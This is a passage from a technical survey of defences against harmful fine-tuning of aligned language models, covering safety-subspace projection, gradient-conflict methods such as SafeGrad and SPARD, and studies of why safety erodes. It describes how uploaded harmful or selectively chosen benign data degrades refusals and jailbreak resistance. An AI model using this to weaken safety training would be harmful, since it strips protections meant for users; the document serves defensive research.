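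| GuardSpace | 2.8% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.8% | 2.4% |

GuardSpace stayed close to the original model's 2.4% throughout, and its average task accuracy was slightly higher than with undefended training. The undefended figures are noisy, and SafeInstr had only one safe example for every ten harmful ones, but neither fact accounts for such a large gap. Safe LoRA did far worse here than in Hsu and colleagues' tests, even though Zhang, Yang and colleagues projected 40 layers. The task seems to matter, since at a 10% ratio Safe LoRA's ASR was 36.0% on GSM8K but 5.6% on AGNews.

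The advantage was smaller on a stronger model. On Gemma-2-9B-IT, again with GSM8K and 10% harmful data, GuardSpace and SafeInstr both had an ASR of 2.8%, but accuracy was 70.2% with GuardSpace and 76.2% with SafeInstr. The model had scored 77.2% before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning with either method lowered its accuracy.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, start from a similar matrix of activations, collected from harmful prompts with refusals, but use it to change coordinates. Safety behaviour may be spread across many individual weights. Their method, WSR-Tune, rewrites the weights using the eigenvectors as new axes, so that a few of the new coefficients carry more of the safety behaviour. It freezes the coefficients to which the loss on the safe set is most sensitive and trains the others. The axes stay fixed during training.

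Kim and colleagues compared this with freezing ordinary weights in a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B. They averaged scores over plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. The average score, where lower is safer, was 53.8 after ordinary fine-tuning, 18.4 with half of the original weights frozen, and 14.7 with only 10% of the new coefficients frozen. The choice of coordinates therefore greatly affected how much the provider had to freeze.

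### OASIS: projecting before the customer arrives

*OASIS* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses projection earlier, while the provider is preparing the model for all its customers. Some preparation methods disturb a model during safety training to make it more robust to later harmful fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues argue that the directions of these disturbances often conflict with the gradients from harmful examples, and that this can instead help the model learn harmful behaviour. OASIS projects the disturbances so that they are orthogonal to the harmful gradients. It concentrates training on layers that it adaptively selects as critical for safety.

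OASIS derives its directions from harmful gradients, so it does not need a base model. In tests on four models with SST-2, GSM8K and AGNews, its ASR was about 60% lower than that of competing methods, and task accuracy remained stable. But like other defences that prepare the model in advance, OASIS does not limit updates once a customer's fine-tuning job begins.

### The rank of safety gradients

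Defences that fix a subspace in advance all need safety to depend on relatively few directions, because protecting most directions would leave the model little room to learn the customer's task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* by comparing safety gradients, which come from the loss on safe examples, with gradients from ordinary tasks. The gradient for a weight matrix is also a matrix, and its rank is the number of independent directions needed to build it. They found that safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, while task gradients spread over many more dimensions. The two are often negatively correlated, so a step that helps the task tends to harm safety. They also found that a single example was enough to estimate the main safety direction.

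Their defence, safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF), removes the components of the training gradients that conflict with the low-rank safety subspace. They prove that training still converges on the customer's task while the drift in safety stays within a bound. In their experiments, SPF maintained task performance and recovered nearly all of the original model's safety, even when the fine-tuning was adversarial. Estimating the direction from one example would also take little compute to repeat as the model changes. SafeGrad, by Yi and colleagues, recomputes its direction from a batch of safe examples at every step.

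*Safety at One Shot* (2026) supports the single-example finding. Across several models, the gradient from one refusal example occupied nearly the same subspace as the average gradient from a batch, which suggests that different safe examples change a model's weights in much the same direction.

A short example's gradient must have low rank, because each token position adds a matrix of rank one to the gradient of a layer's weights. An example of 30 tokens can't produce a rank above 30, whatever it is about, so a fair comparison of safe and task examples needs examples of similar length. The agreement between different safe examples is stronger evidence of a small safety subspace, because the number of tokens doesn't guarantee it. But such a subspace is of limited use if ordinary tasks need the same directions. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025)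 found that subspaces that amplify safe behaviour also amplify useful behaviour.

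## Two studies of whether safety has its own directions in weight space

Two studies challenge the premise of projecting updates with a fixed safety subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for directions specific to safety in five Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and found none. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that training that initially avoids safety-sensitive directions drifts into them later.

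### Looking for a safety subspace

Ponkshe and colleagues start, like Safe LoRA, from the difference between a model's aligned and base weights. They use singular value decomposition to rank the directions in that difference for each weight matrix. The top $k$ directions are the columns of $U_k$ and span the candidate safety subspace. Multiplying an update by $P_k = U_k U_k^\top$ keeps the part inside the subspace, and multiplying by $I - P_k$ keeps the rest.

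They then fine-tuned each aligned model on 20,000 maths problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful BeaverTails examples. For each update $\Delta$, they calculated the share of its squared size inside the subspace:

$$\mathcal{E}_k(\Delta) = \frac{\lVert P_k \Delta \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Delta \rVert_F^2}$$

Harmful updates did not concentrate in the subspace, which is evidence against its being specific to safety. The share lying in it grew linearly with $k$ for both kinds of update, as it did for random directions.

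The top directions did affect behaviour more than random ones. To measure this effect, the researchers added only the projected part of each update to the aligned model. GPT-4o-mini rated the harmfulness of answers to AdvBench requests from 1 to 5, and GSM8K measured what the model had learned from the maths data. The table gives results for the top quarter of directions and for a random quarter from the same decomposition.

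| Model | Harmfulness, aligned → full update | Top quarter | Random quarter | Accuracy, aligned → full update | Top quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 13% → 36% | 21% | 16% |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 47% → 61% | 53% | 50% |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.55 | 61% → 72% | 64% | 63% |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 | 20% → 30% | 24% | 23% |
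| Qwen-2.5 7B | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.44 | 74% → 81% | 74% | 75% |

The top directions amplified the effect of harmful training in all five models and the effect of maths training in four. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any update along these directions changes behaviour a lot, whatever it teaches. In the abstract of an earlier version, *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, they write that subspaces which amplify safe behaviour also amplify unsafe behaviour. This raises doubts about Safe LoRA, which keeps the part of a suspicious update that lies along the alignment directions. In these tests, that part did more damage than a random part of about the same size.

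The symmetry between harm and usefulness is weaker in the larger models, though. In Llama-2 7B, the top quarter reproduced 36% of the rise in harmfulness and the random quarter 10%. For the gain in accuracy, the figures were 40% and 30%. Gaps of one percentage point in accuracy are too small to prove much, but they don't rule out directions that matter somewhat more for safety than for maths.

Ponkshe and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing the top directions from updates trained on a mixture with 20% harmful data. This reduced harmfulness and accuracy together. Compared with removing random directions, it reduced accuracy faster and harmfulness at a similar rate, so the provider would have gained nothing by targeting the alignment directions. Projecting one layer at a time in the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model didn't separate the drop in harmfulness from the drop in accuracy either.

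The difference between aligned and base weights contains everything the developer taught the model after pretraining, including how to follow instructions, which helps explain why its main directions are general-purpose. The researchers therefore built another candidate subspace by training base models only on BeaverTails answers labelled safe. The results were similar, but this training didn't make the models very safe, so the resulting weight changes are weak evidence of where safety lies. Llama-2 7B still had a harmfulness rating of 3.54, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for Meta's aligned version. A version of Llama-3.2 1B trained on people's preferences between safer and less safe answers showed the same pattern, which partly addresses this weakness.

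### Overlap between updates and between activations

A safety subspace might still exist somewhere else. To check, Ponkshe and colleagues compared whole updates with each other. For updates $V$ and $W$, they took the fewest directions that hold a chosen share of each one's squared size and put them in the columns of $Q_V$ and $Q_W$. The mode subspace overlap is

$$\text{MSO}(V, W) = \frac{\lVert Q_V^\top Q_W \rVert_F^2}{\min(k_V, k_W)}$$

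where $k_V$ and $k_W$ are the numbers of directions. It is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. Two random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space have an expected overlap of $\max(k_V, k_W)/d$. The floor and a wall of a room, for example, are planes that share one of their two directions, so their overlap is 0.5. This is less than the 0.67 expected of two random planes in three dimensions.

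All pairs of updates overlapped more than chance, but the harmful update overlapped more with the maths update than with the update from the developer's alignment training. The harmful and alignment updates were never the most similar pair, although one might expect them to share a safety subspace because they push safety in opposite ways. For the models trained only on safe answers, the safety update overlapped most with the maths update.

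This measure squares every term, so it ignores sign, and an update has an overlap of 1 with its exact reversal. It therefore can't show whether harmful training undoes alignment training along the directions they do share. The harmful and maths updates also started from the same weights, which may account for some of their similarity.

The researchers ran the same comparison on activations, using 5,000 prompts each from a maths dataset and two harmful sets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen (statements about social groups). In some models, the maths prompts overlapped more with one of the harmful sets than the harmful sets did with each other. But two kinds of prompt can occupy the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. If harmful prompts give activations near +1 along one direction and harmless ones near −1, the overlap is 1, yet a threshold at zero separates them. Ponkshe and colleagues accept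 that adding or removing a single activation direction can switch refusal on or off in a given model. They dispute that such directions form a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives fine-tuning.

A theoretical result also gives reason to expect entanglement. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues studied "spillover", the unintended changes that fine-tuning on a few examples causes elsewhere. For a least-squares loss, they proved a lower bound on spillover that depends on tangent-space overlap, which is roughly how much the weight changes that affect the training examples also affect other inputs.

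### How curvature can cause drift

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* assumes that safety is concentrated in a few directions and examines whether training can avoid them. Near the aligned weights $\theta^*$, a small change $\Delta\theta$ raises the safety loss by about $\frac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$. $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how strongly the model's output probabilities on safety examples respond to each change in the weights. The eigenvectors of $F$ with the $d$ largest eigenvalues span the sensitive subspace, and $P$ projects onto it.

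With $n$ weights, a random update would have only about $d/n$ of its squared length in this subspace, so it should be almost harmless. But the updates in real training aren't random, and the fine-tuning gradient $g$ changes as the weights move. After a short training time $t$, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g + O(t^3)$$

where $\nabla g$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss, its curvature. Even if $g$ has no component in the sensitive subspace, the curvature term can have one. The paper defines an Alignment Instability Condition with three parts:

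1. Low-rank sensitivity: the $d$ largest eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the others add up to almost nothing.
2. Initial orthogonality: the gradient starts almost outside the sensitive subspace, so $\lVert P g \rVert \le \varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$.
3. Curvature coupling: the curvature term points into the subspace, so $\lVert F^{1/2} P (\nabla g)\,g \rVert \ge \gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

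A model with two weights, $x$ and $y$, both starting at 0, shows the effect. Let the fine-tuning loss be $-x - xy$ and the safety loss $50y^2$, so safety depends only on $y$. The fine-tuning gradient is $(-1-y, -x)$, which is $(-1, 0)$ at the start. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes $x$ to 0.1 and leaves $y$ at 0. But the gradient now has a component of −0.1 along $y$, and the next four steps take $y$ to 0.01, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.10, raising the safety loss to 0.005, 0.045, 0.18 and 0.5. With very small steps, $y$ grows roughly as $t^2/2$ and the safety loss as $12.5t^4$, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16. The paper gives this fourth-power growth as its main result and calls the degradation "structurally inevitable" under the condition.

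### What is proved and what is measured

The researchers prove that, under the condition, movement into the sensitive subspace (weighted by $F^{1/2}$) is at least $\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2$ minus smaller terms. The proof applies to a short initial period of training with infinitely small steps.

Their step from movement to damage has a gap. The quadratic approximation to the safety loss leaves an error of order $t^3$, which for small $t$ is larger than the $t^4$ they want to establish. In the two-weight model, suppose the safety loss is $50(y - x^2/2)^2$ instead. The Fisher matrix at the start is the same, so the condition still holds. But training now moves the weights almost exactly along the curve $y = x^2/2$, where the safety loss is zero. The table shows the safety loss at $t = 0.4$, with and without a fixed filter that removes the $y$ component of every update.

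| Safety loss | Undefended training | Fixed filter on $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $50y^2$ | 0.33 | 0 |
| $50(y - x^2/2)^2$ | 0.0005 | 0.32 |

The filter column matters for the defences in the previous section. The paper argues that projection gives only temporary protection unless the provider keeps updating it, but its drift theorem describes training without a filter. If a provider removes the protected component from every update, as SaLoRA does for a layer's outputs, the weights can't drift in that direction. Such a filter fails only if the sensitive directions turn as the weights change. This happens with the table's second safety loss, where the sensitive direction starts along $y$ and then tilts towards $x$, which the filter doesn't block. An appendix to the paper allows for turning, but only as a correction to the drift bound that the coupling must outweigh. It doesn't prove that turning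 makes a fixed filter fail. In a June 2026 abstract, Turbal, Metevier and colleagues describe the same framework more cautiously, saying that static protection "can fail" under these conditions.

The experiments test only parts of the theory. Using gradients from 100 safe BeaverTails answers, the researchers found that a few eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix were much larger than the rest. This supports the first part of the condition, although with only 100 gradients, at most 100 of the 4,096 eigenvalues could be non-zero. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, $\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$, for each finished update. When they trained all the weights, the score separated the harmful and misleading datasets from the benign ones, with one exception. With LoRA, which most of the defences here use, there was no such clear relationship.

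The overlap score measures where training ended, so it can't separate drift caused by curvature from updates that pointed into the subspace from the start. The researchers did not measure curvature coupling, which they say would take too much compute for models of this size. The claim of inevitability also looks too strong for LoRA on benign data. Llama-3.2-3B had a harmfulness rating of 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on either dialogue summaries or 100 GSM8K problems.

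### The reply from low-rank safety gradients

Zhang, Hu and colleagues and *Safety at One Shot* both report that safety gradients are low-rank. In *Safety at One Shot*, 20 directions held between 86% and 95% of a safety gradient's squared size, depending on the model. Gradients from single refusals had overlaps of 0.75 to 0.94 with the gradient from a whole batch, by the same formula that Ponkshe and colleagues use. These results are compatible with those of Ponkshe and colleagues, because they compare safety gradients with each other, while Ponkshe and colleagues compare safety updates with task updates. Safety could depend on 20 directions and share all of them with maths. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also often found safety and task gradients opposed, which is compatible too, since two gradients can only oppose each other if they overlap.

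The two studies conflict mainly over whether safety can improve without hurting task performance. Ponkshe and colleagues say that filtering along alignment directions improves safety only with a proportional loss in task performance. *Safety at One Shot* describes a repair with almost no such loss. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and 100 harmful examples, then trained it for ten epochs on a single refusal. The ASR, as judged by the HarmBench classifier, fell from 93.6% to 0%, and GSM8K accuracy stayed at 84.7%. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the ASR fell from 96.4% to 10.0%, and accuracy from 80.3% to 80.2%.

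Ponkshe and colleagues deleted parts of a finished update, using directions from the developer's training, while the repair added new steps based on the safety gradient of the damaged model. The repair is therefore evidence against extending their trade-off to every possible set of directions, but it doesn't contradict their result for alignment directions. The repair may also have made models refuse more harmless requests, which none of the study's seven listed benchmarks is designed to detect. Its effect depended on which refusal was used. In Llama-2-7B, a refusal about illegal activity reduced the ASR from 95.2% to 0.6%, but one about malware reduced it only to 16.4%, so safe examples don't all push a model in quite the same direction.

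*LSSF* (2026) reports findings against both objections. Its method restores safety after fine-tuning by adding back the main components of a "safety vector", and the paper reports that the subspace spanned by these components stays stable during fine-tuning and is isolated from general capabilities. But it also says that the safety vectors used by an earlier method, RESTA, contain components that suppress general capability, so the separation may appear only after careful filtering. *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) also partly supports the stability claim. It proposes that fine-tuning tends to undo earlier training along a persistent direction, set by the early stages of training.

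### Fixed and recomputed directions

A subspace fixed in advance may go out of date as the model changes, and it may contain directions that the customer's task needs. The results for GuardSpace, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, suggest that the loss in task performance varies from model to model.

SafeGrad and SPARD instead recompute the safety gradient during training. This lets them track a safety subspace that rotates, except for changes within a single step and errors due to noise from the small batch of safe examples. Recomputing the gradient can't separate directions that safety and the task share. If safety occupies 20 of 4,096 directions and the task gradient is spread evenly over all of them, removing those 20 reduces the gradient's squared size by about 0.5%. But Ponkshe and colleagues found that some directions affect behaviour much more than expected from their share of an update,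 so the loss of accuracy could be disproportionately large.

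## SafeGrad: removing the part of a gradient that opposes safety

SafeGrad recomputes the safety gradient at every training step and compares it with the gradient from the customer's data. If following the customer's gradient would make the model less safe, the provider removes the part responsible and keeps the rest. Yi and colleagues, who designed the method, also replace the usual loss on safe examples with one that keeps the model's predictions close to its original ones. In their main test, the two changes together kept the ASR below 5% even when a quarter of the customer's data was harmful. How much each change contributed is less clear.

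### Origins in continual and multi-task learning

The projection comes from continual learning, in which a model learns a series of tasks and should not forget the earlier ones. An early method called GEM stored some examples from each old task and tried to stop every training step from raising the loss on any of those tasks. Enforcing a separate constraint for each task was slow. Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, replaced these constraints with a single one on the average loss. If the new task's gradient $g$ points against $g_{\text{ref}}$, the average gradient of a random batch of stored examples, A-GEM uses the nearest gradient that doesn't:

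$$\tilde{g} = g - \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert g_{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}\, g_{\text{ref}}$$

This is much faster, but the model can now forget one old task as long as the average holds up.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, used the same projection to train models on several tasks at once. They call two gradients conflicting if the cosine of the angle between them is negative. Their method, PCGrad, projects each gradient in a conflicting pair to be perpendicular to the other, then adds the results. They stress that conflict alone isn't harmful, because the plain sum still points the right way for the combined loss. It does harm when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss surface curves sharply. A training step then helps the dominant task less than expected and hurts the other task more than expected. Harmful uploads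 can easily create this imbalance, since safe examples produce only a small gradient in a model that still refuses.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step and works well only if the tasks take turns in random order. This dependence on order suggests that removing the conflicting part of a gradient may not always be correct. SafeGrad avoids the ordering problem because it has only two gradients and projects only one of them. It uses A-GEM's formula, with the safe set in place of the stored examples.

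### The algorithm

Let $g_c$ be the customer's gradient and $g_s$ the safety gradient. At each training step, the provider's software does the following:

1. Draw a batch of the customer's examples and compute $g_c$.
2. Draw a batch from the safe set and compute $g_s$.
3. Calculate the dot product $g_c \cdot g_s$.
4. If it is negative, replace the customer's gradient with $g_c' = g_c - \frac{g_c \cdot g_s}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2}\, g_s$. Otherwise, keep $g_c' = g_c$.
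5. Add the weighted safety gradient to get $g = g_c' + \rho\, g_s$.
6. Update the weights: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, g$.

Yi and colleagues set $\rho$ to 1 by default. The test in step 3 works because a small step against a gradient $g$ changes the safety loss by about $-\eta\, g_s \cdot g$. A negative dot product therefore means the customer's update would raise the safety loss.

Suppose the customer's gradient is (3, −1) and the safety gradient is (0, 2). Their dot product is −2, so the gradients conflict. The squared length of the safety gradient is 4, so the projected gradient is (3, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, 0). Adding the safety gradient gives (3, 2). The table compares this with simpler choices, using the same first-order approximation and a learning rate of 0.1.

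| Method | Gradient used | Change in customer's loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | (3, −1) | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| Plain sum of the two gradients | (3, 1) | −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Projection only | (3, 0) | −0.9 | 0 |
| SafeGrad | (3, 2) | −0.7 | −0.4 |

PCGrad would also trim the safety gradient, to (0.6, 1.8), because it treats the two tasks as equals. SafeGrad gives safety priority.

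The plain sum also reduces the safety loss in this example, and it differs from SafeGrad only in how much weight it gives to the safety gradient. This is true in general. When the gradients conflict, SafeGrad's update can be rewritten as

$$g = g_c + (\rho + a)\, g_s, \qquad a = \frac{|g_c \cdot g_s|}{\lVert g_s \rVert^2} = |\cos\phi|\,\frac{\lVert g_c \rVert}{\lVert g_s \rVert}$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the gradients. In the example, $a$ is 0.5. The projection therefore acts as an extra safety weight that adjusts itself at every step, which the fixed weights in SafeInstr and Lisa can't do. In the earlier toy model, where the harmful examples outpulled the safe ones by 247.5 to 1, the extra weight would be 247.5, exactly enough to cancel the harmful pull.

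A real model receives many kinds of harmful request, and one average safety gradient can't represent them all. For example, if the safety gradient (0, 2) is the average for two safe examples with gradients (4, 2) and (−4, 2), SafeGrad's update (3, 2) lowers the loss on the first example by 1.6 but raises it on the second by 0.8. GEM's separate constraints would have ruled out this update. Yi and colleagues train with AdamW, which can also undo the projection because it rescales each coordinate of the gradient. If the safety gradient is (1, 2), the projected gradient (2, −1) is perpendicular to it, but rescaling both coordinates to the same size gives (1, −1), which isn't perpendicular to it. Adding the safety gradient in step 5 leaves some margin for errors like this.

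A provider could protect several directions at once. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, do this for the opposite problem, in which safety training damages a model's general abilities. They compute a gradient for each of several small datasets covering abilities such as reasoning and coding. They then remove the part of each safety gradient that lies in the subspace spanned by the ability gradients, which they recompute periodically. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B first on safe answers and then on preferences, the projection increased the average gain from 34.0% to 42.7%. They describe the protection as a first-order approximation and don't claim that it guarantees safety or general ability over a whole training run.

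### Keeping the original model's predictions

Yi and colleagues argue that the ordinary loss is a poor guide to safety because it looks only at the tokens in the reference refusals. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which compares two whole probability distributions. If the original model gives token $v$ a probability $P_0(v)$ and the model in training gives it $P(v)$, the divergence is

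$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_0 \,\|\, P) = \sum_v P_0(v) \log \frac{P_0(v)}{P(v)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. The safety loss is its average over the safe set, and the original model stays frozen.

Suppose the original model begins its answer to a harmful request with "I" 90% of the time, "Sorry" 9% of the time and "Sure" 1% of the time, and fine-tuning then swaps the last two probabilities. If the reference refusal begins with "I", the ordinary loss on that token is 0.105 before and after, so it doesn't reflect the change. The KL divergence rises from 0 to 0.176, and a step to reduce it makes "Sorry" more likely and "Sure" less likely.

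The KL loss is lowest when the model predicts exactly what it did before fine-tuning, so it should not push the model to refuse more often than before. This probably makes exaggerated safety less likely than with the ordinary loss, which keeps rewarding higher probabilities for refusals. But the provider can't use the KL loss to correct unsafe answers that the original model already gave.

The KL loss also affects when the projection takes effect. At the first step, the model is identical to the original, so the KL gradient is zero and the customer's update is unaltered. After a small movement $\Delta\theta$, the KL loss is about $\frac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^\top F \Delta\theta$, where $F$ is the Fisher matrix from the previous section, and its gradient is about $F\Delta\theta$. The safety gradient therefore opposes any movement that has changed the model's answers to harmful requests. If the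 customer's data keeps moving the model in the same direction, the two gradients will conflict even when that data is harmless.

### SafeGrad's results

The main test, on Gemma-3-4B and SST-2, is the one in which SafeInstr and Lisa lost much of their effect as harmful examples replaced benign ones. Yi and colleagues also tried two other defences. In BESA, the provider trains on safe examples containing a secret trigger and then adds the trigger to users' prompts. In PTST, the provider fine-tunes without a safety instruction and adds one when people use the model.

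| ASR at a harmful ratio of | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BESA | 5.0% | 11.1% | 17.0% | 20.2% | 22.5% |
| PTST | 3.7% | 7.3% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 19.7% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% |

At a ratio of 5%, SafeGrad was no better than SafeInstr, which had an ASR of 3.1%. But as the ratio rose, SafeGrad's ASR hardly changed, while SafeInstr's reached 37.5%. SafeGrad's average task accuracy was 93.7%, compared with 94.3% for undefended fine-tuning.

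The results were similar on other tasks and models. Averaged over the harmful ratios, the ASR was 3.9% on AGNews and 3.8% on GSM8K. On SST-2, it was 2.9% for Llama-3-8B and 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on GSM8K was higher with SafeGrad (66.2%) than with undefended fine-tuning (60.0%). This may be because fine-tuning on a small maths dataset can make a capable model worse at maths, and the KL loss limits how far the model changes.

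SafeGrad also needed very little safe data. At a harmful ratio of 10%, the ASR was 4.6% with 10 safe examples, 3.5% with 20 and 3.9% with 200. Replacing the KL loss with the ordinary loss gave an ASR of 31.5% with 10 safe examples, and it took at least 100 to match the KL version. Training lasted about 1,000 steps, so the model would have seen the same 10 refusals hundreds of times. It probably memorised them and then learned little more from the ordinary loss about other requests. The KL loss provides more information per example because it compares the probabilities of all possible tokens.

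Other teams have found weaker protection. Liu and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3-8B on GSM8K and measured an ASR of 13.1% with clean data and 15.5% to 18.5% at harmful ratios from 5% to 20%. They used a different judge, so their ASRs aren't comparable with those above, but the ASR again changed little between 5% and 20%. Chen and colleagues also got much worse results than the original paper in some of their tests.

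### Does gradient conflict explain the damage?

Yi and colleagues blame conflicting gradients for the failure of earlier defences. As evidence, they measured the cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient at different harmful ratios:

| Harmful ratio | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |

These values are larger in size than chance would suggest, since two random directions in a space of a million weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.001 in size. The steady fall also supports the claim that harmful examples cause the conflict. At a ratio of 25%, the cosine stayed negative throughout training until the projection raised it to zero.

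Harmless data may also cause conflict. *Jailbreak to Protect* (2026) scores training gradients by whether they degrade safety, and reports negative scores on GSM8K as well as on harmful data, for ordinary fine-tuning and for two defences, including SafeInstr. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also often found safety and task gradients opposed. The cosine of 0.02 may therefore be specific to the data and model that Yi and colleagues used, or some batches may have had negative values that this figure doesn't show. SafeGrad would still work as intended on such data, since it projects any conflicting gradient. But a provider couldn't treat a conflict as proof that a customer had uploaded something harmful.

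Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They ranked examples from Alpaca by how closely their gradients resembled the gradient from harmful data, then trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 100 least similar. The ASR, as judged by GPT-4o mini, rose from 6.2% to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples. Choosing the 100 examples by a second ranking method gave 66.7%. They conclude that conflict affects how severe the damage is but isn't necessary for it.

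This doesn't test SafeGrad directly, because Guo and colleagues selected examples by their similarity to harmful data, whereas SafeGrad measures how much the gradient opposes safe answers at every step. An example can look nothing like harmful data and still weaken refusals. Their explanation is that harmless fine-tuning makes the model's final layers much more sensitive to changes that affect refusal. In one part of the last layer, their measure of this sensitivity rose by a factor of 11.2. If so, SafeGrad's first-order approximation may become less accurate in the layers that matter most, because even an update perpendicular to the safety gradient can increase the safety loss when that loss curves sharply.

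### Projection or KL loss?

Even when all the customer's data is harmful, the cosine is only −0.16, so the component of the customer's gradient along the safety gradient is 16% as long as the whole gradient. When 25% of the data is harmful, it is 5% as long. Removing this component can still matter, because it accounts for all the first-order increase in the loss on the safe batch, and these increases add up over 1,000 steps.

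But adding the safety gradient would often cancel this component anyway. If the two gradients were equally long and their cosine were −0.05, the projection would increase the safety gradient's weight only from 1 to 1.05. At that cosine, the weight would double only if the customer's gradient were 20 times as long as the safety gradient. A ratio that large is plausible while the model still refuses reliably, and almost certain in the first few steps with the KL loss. Later in training, the ratio depends on how far the model has drifted.

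The published comparisons don't separate the two effects. At a harmful ratio of 20%, Yi and colleagues measured an ASR of 32.7% for SafeInstr, 11.7% for SafeGrad with the ordinary loss and 4.4% for SafeGrad with the KL loss. Switching SafeGrad to the KL loss therefore lowered the ASR by about 7 points. Part of the 21-point drop from SafeInstr to SafeGrad with the ordinary loss may come from a tenfold difference in safety weight rather than from the projection, because SafeInstr's weight in this test was only about 0.1, while SafeGrad added the full safety gradient at every step.

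With only 10 safe examples, the KL loss lowered the ASR more than the projection did. At a harmful ratio of 10%, the ASR was 51.0% without a defence, 31.5% with the projection and the ordinary loss, and 4.6% with the projection and the KL loss. Yi and colleagues don't report a run with the KL loss but no projection, which would show how much the KL loss lowers the ASR by itself.

Another of the paper's tests suggests that the KL loss could provide most of the protection if the provider gave it enough weight. Raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 100 reduced the ASR from 4.4% to as low as 3.4%, and accuracy from 93.9% to 92.8%. When $\rho$ is 100, the projection adds little to the total weight unless the customer's gradient is hundreds of times as long as the safety gradient, so that run was probably close to a simple KL penalty. If so, the projection's main benefit may be letting the provider use a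 lower weight and keep about one more percentage point of accuracy.

Some defences use a KL penalty without projection. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) adds one to the ordinary training loss with a fixed weight of 3 and applies it to tokens associated with safety. Comparing it with SafeGrad wouldn't isolate the effect of projection, because the two methods also differ in which tokens they protect and how they build the reference distribution.

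### Computing cost

SafeGrad computes a second gradient at every step, and the KL loss also requires predictions from the original model. Yi and colleagues measured GPU memory use of 7.3 gigabyte-hours for undefended fine-tuning, 14.4 for SafeGrad with the ordinary loss, and 27.7 for SafeGrad with the KL loss. They recommend the ordinary loss when compute is limited.

The slowdown varies widely between setups. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K with LoRA took Chen and colleagues 253 minutes without a defence and 390.5 minutes with SafeGrad, an increase of 54%. Liu and colleagues trained all the weights, and SafeGrad increased the time from 0.19 to 1.47 hours, nearly eightfold.

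A provider could probably avoid some of this. With LoRA, it can get the original model's predictions by switching off the added matrices, so it doesn't need a second copy of the model in memory. The safe set is also fixed, so the provider could compute those predictions once and reuse them for every customer.

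## SPARD: correcting each step with safe examples chosen for relevance and diversity

SafeGrad changes the direction of a training step, while SPARD limits the safety loss. Training on the customer's data can change the model freely until the loss on a safe example passes the limit. The provider's software then corrects the weights with a step on that example. SPARD also picks a new set of safe examples for each customer, so that they resemble the customer's data without repeating one another. In tests by its designers, Chen and colleagues, SPARD had a lower average ASR than SafeInstr, Lisa and SafeGrad, and the model kept most of what it had learned from the customer's data. Their ablations suggest that the correction accounts for far more of these results than the choice of examples, and that the correction is usually much smaller than the projection they derive.

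### A limit instead of a weight

Where SafeInstr and Lisa give safety a fixed weight, Chen and colleagues state a constrained problem:

$$\min_\theta \; L_{\text{customer}}(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{safe}}(\theta) \le \tau$$

The provider then doesn't have to guess how much of an upload is harmful. In the earlier toy model, where a refusal probability of $r$ gives a safety loss of $-\log r$, limiting that loss to 0.2 keeps $r$ at 82% or more, whatever the customer uploads. Mixing in three safe examples for every ten harmful ones would leave $r$ at 23%.

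SPARD approaches the constrained problem with two moves at every training step. The software first takes an ordinary step on a batch of the customer's data:

$$\theta^+ = \theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{customer}}(\theta)$$

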